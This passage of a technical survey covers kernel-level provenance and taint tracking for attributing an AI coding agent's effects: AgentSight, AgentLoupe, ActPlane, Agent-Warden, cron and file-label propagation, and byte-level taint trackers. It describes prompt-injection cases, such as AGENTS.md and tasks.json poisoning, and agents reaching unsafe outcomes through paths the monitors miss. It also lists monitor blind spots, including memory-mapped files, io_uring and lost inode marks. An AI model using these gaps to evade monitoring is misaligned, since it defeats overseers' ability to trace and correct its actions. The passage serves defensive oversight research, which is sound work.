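Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, with three runs each. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for understanding a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a project. Bao, Liu and colleagues later measured AgentSight on similar tasks in *AgentLoupe* (2026) and found slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. The differences between the two sets mean little, because the 4.9% for writing code amounts to 1.1 seconds and a model's response time can easily vary by that much. Both sets show a slowdown of a few percent. There is much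 less evidence on AgentSight's accuracy, because Zheng and colleagues evaluated it through three case studies and did not count correct and false links.

### Why a match in time is an inference

A model response does not include the PID of the process that will carry it out, and the kernel does not record which response led to that process. AgentSight infers the link afterwards from lineage, timing and arguments. If two sub-agents both run `bash report.sh` within the same half second, those criteria cannot show which response led to which process.

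Wong and Chen built a matcher that declines to choose in such cases. For a declared command s, let K(s) be the set of observed processes that started within a limited window, at most three seconds by default, and whose program or arguments fit the command. The matcher φ then follows the rule

φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and φ(s) = ⊥ otherwise,

where ⊥ means that it makes no link. It marks every link it does make as inferred and non-causal. In tests with artificial event records, the matcher made no link when several processes fitted, while a version forced to pick the nearest one made false links. But when Wong and Chen left the true process out of the record and kept one similar process, the matcher could link the command to the wrong one. They call this "false uniqueness". A single candidate shows only that the recorder captured one, so the quality of the match depends on how few processes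 the recorder misses.

Bao and colleagues record the link between prompts and events as the events happen, which avoids having to match them. AgentLoupe detects a new prompt as it passes through the encryption library, assigns a number to the thread that sent it, and copies that number to the processes that follow. Each kernel event is then labelled with the number of a particular prompt. The full system added 4.5% to 8.0% to the running time of the three tasks. A recorded link can still be wrong, for instance if one thread in the harness handles prompts for two sub-agents at once. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often labels are missing or false.

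### Passing a label to a child process

When the shell starts `sort`, the label has to survive both the fork and exec, the call that replaces the copied shell with `sort`. If L(p) is the label of process p, the rules are

fork: L(child) := L(parent)
exec: L(p) stays the same

Without the exec rule, the label would disappear when the copied shell became `sort`. Cui and colleagues also add an arrow to the provenance graph at each exec, from the old program to the new one, so an investigator can see which program a process was running before. All the threads of a process share one label. They tested their monitor 30 times on each combination of two storage schemes and two processor types. It followed every expected process start and program change, though in a scenario they had laid out in advance.

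How a tracker stores its labels matters because Linux reuses PIDs. If a tracker kept labels in a table indexed by PID and failed to delete the entry when `sort` exited, an unrelated program that later received the same PID would appear to belong to the agent. Cui and colleagues offer a second scheme that attaches the label to the kernel's record of the process, which disappears when the process does.

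#### Very short-lived processes

Some recorders do not receive an event for each new process, and instead take snapshots of the running processes at intervals. Wong and Chen measured how many child processes this approach misses, with 30 trials for each combination:

| Median lifetime of the child | Interval between snapshots | Children recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
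| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

With a small sales file, `cut` and `sort` would finish within milliseconds, so most snapshots would miss them. A missing process in the middle of the tree is a bigger problem than one at the end, because its children then have no recorded path back to the agent. The snapshot collector, which also monitored files and network connections, made three test workloads take a median of 62% to 409% longer.

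Probes on fork and exec fire for every process, even brief ones, so they are better than snapshots where the user can install them. AgentSight's live view falls back to snapshots when it lacks the privileges for eBPF, so an investigator needs to know which mode produced a record before treating a process's absence as evidence that it never ran.

#### Children that outlive their parent

When the script exits, a program it leaves running in the background gets a new parent but keeps the label it received at the fork. A tracker that works out membership from the current process tree would lose track of the program at this point.

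Under Cui and colleagues' rule, a marked child process marks its parent on exit. They acknowledge that a child reassigned to a new parent may then mark a system process such as systemd, which starts and supervises many of the machine's services. Under the fork rule, every service that systemd started from then on would inherit the agent's mark. To avoid this, the tracker can mark the parent recorded at the fork instead. If that parent is gone, the tracker can log the relation in the provenance graph without marking any running process.

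### ActPlane

ActPlane (June 2026), led by AgentSight's first author, Yusheng Zheng, uses inherited labels to enforce rules on agents. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files that 64 software projects had written for coding agents and found 607 rules that a monitor in the kernel could enforce. A typical rule, "Run the tests before committing", becomes an instruction in ActPlane's rule language to block `git commit` unless the test command has finished successfully since the last change to the source code. A language model translated all 607 rules into this language for about three cents each, and only two needed a second attempt.

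ActPlane stores each label as a 64-bit number in which every bit stands for one tag, and combines labels with a bitwise OR. Using only the last four bits, let 0001 stand for the agent's influence and 0010 for the private sales figures. `cut` inherits 0001 from the shell, and when it reads `sales.csv` its label becomes

0001 OR 0010 = 0011

A bitwise OR computes the union of two sets of tags in a single machine operation. OR never turns a 1 into a 0, so labels only accumulate. The fixed size of 64 bits is enough for a handful of rules about the current job, but the scheme of one tag per session would run out of bits at the 65th session.

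The rules themselves belong to domains, each of which covers a subtree of the process tree. A domain D inherits everything above it:

rules(D) = rules(parent(D)) ∪ local(D)

A rule on the agent's shell applies to all ten programs in the test, however the script starts them. A sub-agent can receive extra rules without affecting its parent, and a checker in the kernel prevents inherited rules from being weakened. Cron starts the night job, so the job is outside the agent's process subtree, and linking it to the agent requires labels stored on files.

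#### The test of 38 rules

Zheng and colleagues sampled 38 of the 607 rules from 15 projects and had a language model write five traces of agent activity for each rule, 190 in all. Two of the five traces obeyed the rule and three broke it: one directly in a tool call, one through a script that the agent wrote and then ran, and one in a supporting file, hidden behind a harmless-looking command. The researchers replayed each trace, let the agent continue for up to five more steps, and used a language model to judge whether the agent ended up complying.

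The ActPlane paper compares ActPlane with three methods that work on tool calls: a language model that approves or blocks each call, a pattern matcher, and FIDES, which tracks labels between calls. It also tests ActPlane without its explanatory messages.

| Method | Violations corrected, of 114 | Permitted traces wrongly disturbed, of 76 | Correct outcomes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model filter | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
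| Pattern matcher | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, against 34–40% for the tool-level methods. All the methods performed similarly on direct violations, but the tool-level methods' detection rates fell almost to zero on hidden violations, where the call they inspected contained nothing forbidden. A log of tool calls has the same weakness for tracing, since `bash report.sh` looks the same whatever the script does. When ActPlane told the agent which rule it had broken, the agent complied after 97.7% of detections. Without these explanations, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of violations, but the agent complied after only 31.4% of those detections.

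Most of the errors came from the translated rules. Zheng and colleagues gave the translating model the evidence from each missed violation and let it revise the rule once, which raised detection to 94.7%. This shows that the rules are easy to repair, but it doesn't predict how well they would detect new violations, because the revised rules were tested on the same traces that had prompted the revisions. The researchers reran only the missed violations, so it is also unclear whether the broader rules would interfere with more permitted work. Overly broad rules had already caused 17 of the 18 false alarms.

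All these figures measure compliance with rules, not attribution accuracy. A trace counts as a success if ActPlane detects a forbidden operation and the agent changes course. The score would have been the same if the label had named the wrong session, or if the process had inherited the agent's tag without using anything the agent produced. An attribution test would need a known source for every effect, several agents running on the same machine, and a count of the tracker's false and missed links.

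ActPlane's overhead is moderate. With 32 rules, it was 1.9% when replaying agent tool calls and 6.5% when compiling the Linux kernel, and with 100 rules it stayed below 8.4%. On 21 realistic coding tasks, ActPlane raised scores by 9.9 points for following the user's request and by 9.7 points for implementation and testing.

#### A fresh subprocess

Labels that only grow will eventually restrict too much. The paper's one-sentence solution is that "spawning a fresh subprocess clears inherited labels". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design, in which labels pass from parent to child at every fork, and with the use of labels for tracing. A harness commonly starts a new shell for each tool call, so if a new process could begin with an empty label, the record might end at the first step.

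The sentence makes more sense if "fresh" means a process that a trusted program starts outside the agent's tree, or if the clearing applies only to tags that the agent created for its own rules. The paper does say that nobody can remove safety labels inherited from a higher authority. Even so, a process that starts without tags may get its command line, environment and input from the agent, which can influence it through any of them. The simplest fix is to use separate tags for restriction and attribution. The restriction tag may be cleared when it gets in the way, but every child process inherits the attribution tag. If a trusted program resets a label, it should log the old label, the new process and the reason so that an investigator can still follow the path.

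#### Effects the kernel cannot observe

The largest test used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that call for unsafe actions, such as leaking credentials or tampering with financial records. Before the agent started, a language model read each task description and wrote rules for the 303 tasks where it found something to enforce. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended unsafely, and 28 of those still did with it, a 74% reduction. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had ended safely without it.

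The remaining 28 cases fell into three groups. In some, the harm was a chat message that left no trace in the operating system. In others, the agent wrote unsafe content into a file, and ActPlane does not inspect file contents. In the rest, the effect took place inside a service, such as a database change or an upload over WebDAV, a protocol for managing files on a web server. Zheng and colleagues report that the rules for these cases were suitable, but the agent reached the same result by a path that the kernel probes did not cover. They conclude that such cases need probes that can interpret the service's own protocol. In the weekly-report example, such a probe could record the upload tool's request to delete files from the storage service, while the kernel probes would record only a connection and some encrypted data.

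## Following files and scheduled jobs after the agent has stopped

When the weekly report is due at night, cron makes a copy of itself (one of the "children copies of cron" in Debian's version of the Linux manual page), and the copy runs the command. The job's process tree therefore runs from cron to its copy, to a shell, and then to `cut`, `sort` and the upload tool. It is separate from the agent's process tree, which ended hours earlier.

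A monitor that follows only the agent's descendants misses the night job's events as well as the link between the two process trees. In Argus, the kernel probes that record operations first look up the current PID in the set of monitored processes and stop if it isn't there. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* gives a sensible reason for this check, which is that it limits the overhead to the agent's processes. But because the night job's processes aren't in that set, Argus never collects their events, and no later analysis can connect them to the agent. AgentSight's filter has the same effect.

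### From the file to whatever reads it

The connection between the afternoon and the night lies in the files, so the tag has to wait there too. The repair has three steps:

1. When the agent's shell writes `report.sh`, a kernel probe copies the shell's tag to the file's inode.
2. When the night job's shell opens the script, another probe copies the tag from the inode to that shell.
3. From there the ordinary rules apply. `cut`, `sort` and the upload tool inherit the tag at the fork, the finished report receives it when they write to it, and the upload tool's connection receives it when the tool contacts the storage service.

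Designs differ on when step 2 happens. AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues, transfers the tag when a process opens the file. Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues, waits until a read returns at least one byte. Waiting avoids a false link when a program opens a file and closes it without reading it, but it relies on the monitor detecting every kind of read.

The read rule covers `report.sh` because an interpreter reads the script as text. If the agent had compiled its report generator instead, the kernel would load it without an ordinary read call from the process, so compiled programs need a separate rule. AgentLoupe has one that passes a program file's tag to the process that executes it. Agent-Warden's exec rule only keeps the tag that the process already had, so a compiled program started by cron could run unmarked.

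### Agent-Warden

Agent-Warden spreads marks by four rules. A child process inherits its parent's mark, a marked process marks any regular file it writes, a marked file marks any process that reads it, and a marked child marks its parent when the child exits. Renaming a file doesn't change its mark, because the mark is on the inode.

Cui and colleagues put the rules into one equation. Let τ be a row of zeros and ones with one place for each process and file, where 1 means marked. Each event has a matrix C with a single 1, in the row of the thing that influences and the column of the thing it influences. Then

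τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

where ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" in place of times and "or" in place of plus. Take three places, in the order agent's shell, `report.sh`, night job. At the start only the shell has a mark, so τ = (1, 0, 0).

- **The shell writes the script.** C has its 1 in row 1, column 2. The product is (0, 1, 0), and τ becomes (1, 1, 0).
- **The job reads the script.** C has its 1 in row 2, column 3, because a read carries influence from the file to the process. The product is (0, 0, 1), and τ becomes (1, 1, 1).

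If a job had instead read `report.sh` before the agent wrote to it, the product for the read would have been (0, 0, 0), and the job would correctly have stayed unmarked. The monitor updates one mark per event without building these matrices, and sends the corresponding arrow to a program outside the kernel, which assembles the provenance graph. Because τ holds a single bit per object, it shows only that some monitored agent was involved, and an investigator has to use the graph to find out which one.

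The monitor has two storage schemes. Warden-Hash keeps a table in kernel memory and is meant for kernels without newer storage features. Warden-Local attaches marks to the kernel's own records. For files, it uses a storage type that dates from Linux 5.10 and automatically deletes an entry when its inode no longer exists, according to eBPF Docs' *Map type BPF_MAP_TYPE_INODE_STORAGE*.

In Cui and colleagues' scripted test, the agent's script wrote a temporary file, and a second process renamed it before an unrelated polling script read it. A tracker that identified files by name would have needed an extra rule to follow the file through the rename. The monitor recovered the whole chain, including the rename and the delayed read, in all 30 runs of each configuration. In a separate stress test that repeated a cycle of process starts and file operations 1,000 times, the monitor added 0.2% to 3.5%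 to the running time. The choice of storage made little difference to the slowdown. On the faster machine, both slowdowns were smaller than the variation between rounds.

The 120 successes are repetitions of one scenario, so they show that the rules work reliably as written. They don't show how often the monitor would be right on a busy machine, since nobody counted false links to files and processes that the agent had not influenced. The polling script also read the file only about 77 seconds into the run, whereas `report.sh` waits for hours.

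#### Where the marks disappear

The length of the wait matters because Agent-Warden's file marks exist only in memory. Linux keeps copies of recently used inodes in memory and discards some when it needs space. The file stays on disk, but any mark attached to the discarded copy is lost. A large backup in the evening could therefore erase the mark on `report.sh` before the job runs, and a reboot would erase it too. Cui and colleagues suggest storing marks in file attributes or an external database, but have not yet implemented either.

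Memory-mapped files are another gap. A program can ask the kernel to make a file appear as part of its memory, then read or change the contents without a system call for each access, so probes on read and write calls miss those accesses. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes a cautious fix in the CamFlow system, which assumes that anything flowing into a process also flows into any memory the process shares, and vice versa. If the upload tool maps a queue file and then reads `report.sh`, CamFlow marks the queue file as well. This creates a false link whenever the tool leaves the queue file unchanged, but it closes the gap without tracking individual memory accesses. AgentLoupe's rule doesn't cover mapped writes, but it partly covers mapped reads because a program has to open a file before it can map it.

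Agent-Warden also misses io_uring, a Linux interface that lets programs queue many input and output requests at once instead of making a separate call for each. Probes on the ordinary calls do not fire for queued requests. CamFlow attaches to the kernel's security checks rather than to individual system calls. A probe at that level is a promising way to cover both ordinary calls and queued requests, though this would need testing on each kernel version. Cui and colleagues also list pipes, shared memory and network connections as future work. The lack of pipe tracking matters little inside the night job, because `cut` and `sort` inherit the mark from their shell before they exchange any data. These gaps matter more when a marked program passes data to a service that was already running.

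### AgentLoupe

An investigator can use Agent-Warden to trace the deletion back to an agent's process, while AgentLoupe is meant to trace it back to the prompt. AgentLoupe gives each prompt a number, called a chain identifier, which passes to files and connections as well as processes.

When one prompt's work touches another's, Bao and colleagues keep the prompts' numbers separate and record a link between them, whereas a cautious tracker would merge them. Suppose prompt 41 produced a notes file on Monday, and on Friday a new session opens the file and then receives prompt 58. The tracker labels the new work 58 and logs a link from 58 to 41. Labels therefore never grow, however often agents reread their old files, and Friday's events aren't merged into one large chain with Monday's.

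One guard stops an older number from replacing the current one, and another stops a number from a different session from doing so. Each blocked transfer still leaves a record with the link, so the influence remains visible even though the label doesn't change.

A label on its own can be misleading. Suppose prompt 41 had led to `report.sh` and prompt 43, in the same session, to `layout.txt`. The night job opens the script and takes the number 41, then opens the layout file and changes to 43. The upload and the deletion appear under prompt 43, although the dangerous command came from prompt 41. The log still contains the earlier transfer, so an investigator who follows the links will find it, but one who searches only for events numbered 41 will not. AgentLoupe also lets users set labels to expire, which reduces noise. A one-week limit would break the link to a monthly job, so the limit has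 to be longer than the longest interval in the scheduler's tables.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two harmful scenarios. In the first, an agent wrote a script and an hourly cron entry, and the script later opened an unauthorised network connection. AgentLoupe traced the script, the scheduled run and the connection back to the model interaction that had produced them. In the second, one session wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and a later session read it and carried it out while answering an ordinary request. AgentLoupe kept the two sessions as separate chains and linked them through the file.

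These are demonstrations on two chosen cases, with 165 and 126 log entries. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would have failed on both, but they did not run the two systems side by side. AgentLoupe's error rates have not been measured. Bao and colleagues had no ready-made test to use, and Wang and colleagues' survey found no benchmark that evaluates a complete provenance chain.

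AgentLoupe's slowdown comes mostly from passing labels along. With label passing switched off, the slowdown fell from 4.5% to 1.7% for understanding a repository, from 8.0% to 3.1% for writing code, and from 7.7% to nothing measurable for compiling a project. Compiling opens many files and starts many processes, so almost all of its slowdown comes from passing labels.

### Marks in memory and marks on disk

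AgentLoupe and ActPlane keep their labels in eBPF maps, and ordinary eBPF maps do not survive a reboot. FlowSh instead stores file labels in extended attributes, which are named values that the filesystem keeps on disk with the inode. Kim and colleagues point out that FlowSh's file labels last across commands, sessions and restarts, and that the ActPlane paper doesn't describe how labels would survive a restart of the monitor.

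A label on disk needs protection from the programs it describes. FlowSh runs each command in a sandbox and discards any label attributes that the command writes. It then attaches its own labels when it applies the command's changes to the real files. Programs outside the sandbox can still alter the labels, because Kim and colleagues trust the rest of the user's computer. The kernel can offer stronger protection. Patchew's *Enable writing xattr from BPF programs*, an archived series of Linux patches, lets eBPF programs set and remove attributes whose names begin with `security.bpf.`. Song Liu's code in the kernel source blocks them from writing any others. A monitor like Agent-Warden could use these attributes to keep its marks on disk.

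Storing labels on disk takes time, though how much depends on the design. A shell call took 412 to 982 milliseconds in FlowSh, compared with 61 to 78 in a permissive sandbox, partly because FlowSh starts a new process to read the labels. A kernel monitor could instead keep a working copy in memory, loading it from the file's attribute when the kernel loads the inode and writing every change back to disk. It should save the attribute before the file's new contents, so that a crash between the two leaves a false mark rather than a missing one.

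Even a mark on disk belongs to one inode on one machine, and work often moves elsewhere:

| What happens to `report.sh` | Mark in kernel memory | Mark in a file attribute |
|---|---|---|
| The user renames it within a filesystem | Stays | Stays |
| The kernel discards the inode from memory | Disappears | Stays |
| The machine reboots | Disappears | Stays |
| Someone copies it while the monitor is running | The copy gets a new mark | The copy gets a new mark |
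| Someone copies it while the monitor is off | The copy has no mark | Depends on the copying program |
| Someone unpacks it from an archive on another machine | Disappears | Depends on the archive and the unpacking program |
| Someone commits it to Git and clones the repository elsewhere | Disappears | Disappears |
| Someone rebuilds a container that held it | Disappears | Disappears with the old container's files |

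While the monitor is running, copies of a marked file are also marked, because the monitor marks whatever a program writes after reading one. Archiving makes the marks less precise. If one file in an archive is marked, the whole archive is marked, and so is every file later unpacked from it. Git has a similar problem, since it can pack many files into one, and it does not store extended attributes in its history.

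A registry of content hashes can restore some of the lost links. When a marked process finishes writing a file, the monitor computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, and stores it with the session's tag. An unchanged copy of `report.sh` then matches the registry on any machine and in any archive or container. A single edit breaks the match, and files with very common contents, such as empty files, can match even if they have no connection to the session. Hashes are therefore a useful backup for tracing files that leave the machine, but they cannot replace marks that spread as programs read and write.

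Some schedulers also span several machines. The Linux manual describes a cluster mode in which many hosts share one directory of job tables and one chosen host runs the jobs. An agent on one machine can therefore write an entry that another machine runs. The second machine's kernel doesn't have the marks that the first machine's kernel made, so the tag has to be stored in the shared files or in a registry that both machines can reach.

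### The scheduler's table

The job table needs a different rule from the script. Cron reloads a table after any change, so the ordinary read rule would mark cron and every job it starts afterwards.

Agent-Warden's exit rule would mark cron even if cron never read the table. The night job becomes marked when it reads `report.sh`. When the job exits, it marks the copy of cron that started it, and when that copy exits, it marks the original cron process. A tracker therefore has to exempt cron from both the read rule and the exit rule, and supply the right label in some other way.

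Suppose the user's table also contains a nightly backup that the user set up by hand. The tracker could attach the agent's tag at three levels:

| What carries the tag | Jobs that start with it |
|---|---|
| The cron process | Every job on the machine until cron restarts |
| The user's whole job table | The report and the user's backup |
| The agent's entry | The report |

Only the third is accurate. Marks on inodes cannot express it because a file has one label for all its lines. FlowSh has the same limitation.

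*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a general method for splitting up such programs. They observed that long-running programs spend their time in a loop that handles one request after another, and all 94 programs they studied had such loops. Their system, BEEP, finds these loops in the compiled program and treats each pass as a separate unit with its own inputs and outputs. It also logs when one unit leaves data in memory for another. In one example, a user opened a harmful link from an email, and a standard audit log connected the resulting file to 225 of the browser's network connections. BEEP reduced the graph from 354 arrows to 23 and still identified the right email. It slowed programs by less than 1.4%.

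BEEP works on logs after the event, but *ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016) spreads taint between units while the programs run, so a tracker could do the same with live labels. Lee and colleagues' sample had no category for schedulers, but cron has the right structure, with one pass through its entries every minute. The memory links are essential here because cron loads the agent's entry in an afternoon pass and runs it in a night pass, and only the stored entry connects the two.

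For cron, a small adapter can do the job without analysing the compiled program:

1. When a marked process changes a job table, the adapter compares the old and new versions and assigns the tag only to entries that are new or different.
2. It stores each tagged entry in a registry, with the user, the schedule and the command.
3. When cron starts a job, the adapter finds the entry with the same user, command and due time, and gives its label to the new process.

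The comparison in the first step matters because programs often replace the whole table. An agent that adds one line may also write the user's existing backup entry back to disk, and a tracker that used only the writer's identity would attribute both entries to the agent. If two entries match in the third step, the adapter should record both as candidates.

With L(e) as the label of the entry, the rules for the job are

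start: L(job) := L(e)
reading a file f: L(job) := L(job) ∪ L(f)

The first rule covers a command written directly into the table, with no separate script. The second covers an entry the user wrote that runs a script the agent later changed. A tracker needs both rules because the agent may have influenced the schedule, the script, or both.

### Timers, startup files, hooks and build servers

FlowSh ends all of a command's processes when the command finishes, but files can still cause effects later because many programs, such as cron, carry out instructions left in them.

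| Where the instructions wait | What starts them | Where the label belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A timer file | systemd, at a set time | The job that the timer starts |
| A shell startup file, such as `.bashrc` | Every new shell the user opens | The added lines |
| A repository hook | Git, when someone commits or merges | The hook's process |
| A build configuration | A build server, after a change arrives | The build that used the change |

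Systemd timers are the easiest of these to trace because systemd keeps each timer and the service it starts in their own files, so a label on the file also applies to the job. The tracker still has to exempt systemd itself, for the same reason it has to exempt cron.

Startup files are harder because the agent's influence is real but very broad. If the agent adds one shortcut to `.bashrc`, every shell the user opens afterwards reads it, and under the ordinary rule everything the user does from then on carries the agent's tag. AgentLoupe's approach works better here because the tracker can log that the shell read the agent's line without changing the shell's label. An investigator can then follow the link if the shortcut turns out to matter. `AGENTS.md` should be treated the same way, since every later session in the project reads it.

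A repository hook runs as a child of the user's own Git command, so the process tree attributes it to the user. The tracker should apply the label to the hook's process and to whatever it writes. A hook can also stop a commit by reporting failure, and the tracker should log that result as a possible influence on Git without labeling every later Git command.

A fixed list of files that other programs will later run will always be incomplete. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a sandbox blocked writes to critical configuration files but not to `.vscode/tasks.json`, which defines tasks for a code editor. An injected instruction changed that file in all three runs. Marking every file the agent writes removes the need to predict which ones another program will run. The list is then needed only for programs that require special handling, such as cron.

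A build server usually runs on another machine and receives the agent's change through version control, which doesn't carry the mark. The commit identifier can be used instead. When a marked Git process creates a commit, the monitor stores the commit's identifier with the session's tag. The build server's log normally includes the identifier of the commit it built, which links the build to the session. If someone later combines or reorders commits, Git gives them new identifiers, and the registry needs an entry linking the new identifiers to the old ones.

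## Tracking data inside a running program

A single tag for a whole process is too coarse when the process does several unrelated things. Suppose the user has written a program that reads `target.txt`, which contains a sales target set by the agent, and `sales.txt`, which contains the user's sales total. The program writes the gap between the two numbers to `gap.txt` and the sales total to `total.txt`. Once the process has read `target.txt`, it carries the agent's tag, so both outputs get the tag, although the agent had no influence on `total.txt`. The result also depends partly on the order of the program's steps, since `total.txt` would have stayed untagged if the program had written it before opening `target.txt`. Byte-level taint tracking avoids this by keeping a separate tag for each byte the program holds.

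### Shadow memory and propagation rules

The tracker stores its marks in shadow memory, a second area of memory that mirrors the program's own. *libdft* (Kemerlis, Portokalidis and colleagues, 2012) describes a layout with one bit of shadow memory for every byte of ordinary memory. The mark for the byte at address A is bit number A mod 8 of shadow byte ⌊A/8⌋, so the mark for address 1,003 is bit 3 of shadow byte 125. The shadow memory is an eighth the size of the memory it covers, or 384 MB for the 3 GB available to a 32-bit Linux program. One bit can only distinguish marked from unmarked, but a second layout in libdft uses a byte of shadow memory for each byte of ordinary memory and can hold eight different tags. The tracker also keeps marks for the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on.

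Each kind of instruction needs a rule. With T(x) as the set of tags on x, the main ones are:

| Instruction | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | y := x | T(y) := T(x) |
| Arithmetic | z := x + y | T(z) := T(x) ∪ T(y) |
| Constant | x := 5 | T(x) := { } |
| Clearing | x := x XOR x | T(x) := { } |
| Table lookup | y := table[i] | T(y) := T(table[i]), and in some trackers also T(i) |

The clearing rule is an exception to the arithmetic rule. XORing a number with itself always gives 0, and compilers often use this to clear a register.

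libdft applies its rules with Pin, an Intel tool that translates a compiled program piece by piece as it runs and can insert extra instructions. Before each original instruction that moves or combines data, libdft inserts a few more that update the shadow memory. It needs neither the source code nor a modified operating system.

The source here is the system call that reads `target.txt`, and the sinks, where the tracker checks the marks, are the calls that write the two outputs. To connect these marks to the file labels already described, the tracker copies the inode's tag into shadow memory at the read and copies the marks back to the output's inode at the write. The tool's author has to specify the copy at the read, because libdft otherwise clears the marks on any data that a system call returns. Without that copy, a marked value that a program saves and reads back would come back unmarked.

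Suppose the target is 120 and the sales total is 100. The user's program then runs as follows:

| Line | Program | Value | Byte-level marks | Process label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `t = read("target.txt")` | t = 120 | T(t) = {a} | {a} |
| 2 | `s = read("sales.txt")` | s = 100 | T(s) = { } | {a} |
| 3 | `g = t - s` | g = 20 | T(g) = {a} | {a} |
| 4 | `write("gap.txt", g)` | | File: {a} | File: {a} |
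| 5 | `write("total.txt", s)` | | File: { } | File: {a} |

The byte-level tracker marks only `gap.txt`. It can also remove tags. If a sixth line set t to 0, the constant rule would remove the tag from t, but the process would keep its label until it exited.

### Influence without copying

The rules in the table follow data from one place to another, and a program can reproduce a value without moving it. Let b be a single bit from the agent's file:

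```
if b == 1:
    c = 1
else:
    c = 0
```

Afterwards c always equals b, but T(c) = { } because the program only assigned a constant to c. Eight such branches would copy a whole byte. This is called an implicit flow, and it is common in ordinary software. For example, it occurs when a program turns the word "yes" in a settings file into an internal switch.

*Dytan*, a 2007 tracker by Clause, Li and Orso that is also built on Pin, has a method for catching such flows. Before the program runs, Dytan works out where the two paths of each branch meet again. When the program reaches the branch, Dytan stores the tags of the condition, here {a}. It adds them to everything the program assigns until the paths meet, then discards the stored copy. If b is 1, the program runs `c = 1` before the paths meet, so c gets the tag.

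A shorter version of the code is harder to track:

```
c = 0
if b == 1:
    c = 1
```

If b is 0, the program assigns nothing between the branch and the meeting point, so no instruction passes the tag to c, even though c's value still reveals b. Dytan finds every location that either path might assign and adds a dummy assignment, in effect `c = c`, to the path that lacks one. This requires knowing in advance which memory each path can change. In compiled code, the address often isn't known until the program runs, so Clause and colleagues limited the method to locations they could identify beforehand.

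A worse problem with following every branch is that it marks almost everything. Suppose the user's program first checks that the target is a number and exits if it isn't. The path that exits doesn't rejoin the other before the program ends, so every later assignment falls under the branch and `total.txt` gets the tag after all. This is right in a narrow sense, since the file would not exist if the check had failed, but it doesn't help an investigator find out where the number in the file came from. Irshad and colleagues cite earlier work in which following all such dependences produced up to 97% false positives on a standard set of test programs, with each output tied to nearly every input. *DejaVuzz* (2025) reports the same kind of over-tainting in a leading tracker for processor circuits.

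A tracker that ignores branches misses some real influence, but it is hard to tell how much. Clause and colleagues marked the input to the Firefox browser and to `gzip`, a compression program, and counted the marked bytes in memory at the end. Without branch tracking, the count was between 20% and almost 45% lower. They compared this with Dytan's most cautious setting rather than a known correct result, so some of the missing marks may have been false. DTA++, a tracker from 2011, passed marks only through selected branches.

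### Marks on addresses

Table lookups cause a similar problem. A program that converts text to capitals may use each letter's number as a position in a table and read the capital from there. The table came with the program and has no tag, so if the tracker checks only the table entry, the agent's text loses its tag when it is converted. The obvious fix, called pointer tainting, is to add the position's tag, T(i), to the result.

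The repair can easily mark too much data. If a marked number selects a customer record, everything the program reads from that record becomes marked, including any addresses stored in it, and then whatever the program reads through those addresses. In 2009 Asia Slowinska and Herbert Bos argued that pointer tainting itself creates the conditions for false positives. They judged it unsuitable for automatically detecting keyloggers, programs that secretly collect what a user types, but accepted that it had some value against attacks that corrupt a program's memory, depending on the processor and operating system.

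*Tainting is not pointless* (2010) replied that the critics had confused these two uses and that many of their objections apply only to the analysis of malicious software. In *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless* (2010), Slowinska and Bos maintained their view of pointers but conceded in the subtitle that "We All See the Point of Tainting".

The rebuttal's distinction is an argument against using pointer tainting for attribution. A defence against memory corruption checks for marked data at a few dangerous points, such as jumps. Finding out where an agent's data went is much closer to the keylogger problem, because the tracker has to follow the data everywhere and a false mark anywhere can mislead. But ignoring addresses can also lose track of data. In Dytan's measurements, a version that ignored both branches and marks on addresses lost about 40% to more than 60% of the marked memory. A sensible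 compromise is to write special rules for known conversion functions, so that capitalising marked text gives marked text, and to ignore marks on other addresses.

### From Dytan to current trackers

Dytan was built for flexibility and was very slow. Compressing a file with `gzip` took about 30 times as long as normal, or 50 times with branch tracking, and used about 240 times the memory. libdft leaves out branch tracking and was much faster, with slowdowns of 1.14 to 6.03 times for common command-line tools and up to 4.83 times for the MySQL database. It also does not track the registers used for floating-point arithmetic, and it clears the tag on any result from them. If the user's program computed the gap as a percentage, `gap.txt` could lose the agent's tag.

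*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) took a different approach to speed by modifying the interpreter that ran Android applications so that it tracked named variables instead of machine instructions. It kept one label for each message between applications and one for each file, and applied a summary rule when a call to the phone's built-in libraries returned. Tracking variables also avoids a failure of instruction-level trackers, in which the register that locates a function's local variables gets a false mark and spreads it to nearly everything. TaintDroid slowed a processor-heavy test by 14% and used 4.4% more memory. The later journal version of *TaintDroid* reports a 32% slowdown on a test of this kind.

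In a trial with 30 popular applications, TaintDroid flagged 105 transmissions of private data. Enck and colleagues judged 37 of them clearly legitimate. Those 37 flags were correct, since the data had left the phone, but a correct flag doesn't show that the transmission was improper. The researchers also acknowledge that TaintDroid misses implicit flows.

Later designs reduced the overhead further. *Minemu* (Bosman, Slowinska and Bos, 2011) uses an emulator written specially for taint tracking. *SelectiveTaint* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2021) rewrites programs before they run so that only selected instructions carry tracking code. *HardTaint* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines advance analysis with the processor's own tracing hardware. *Mystra* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, presents a tracker called Shar for JavaScript and Python.

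| Tracker | What it follows | Running time compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
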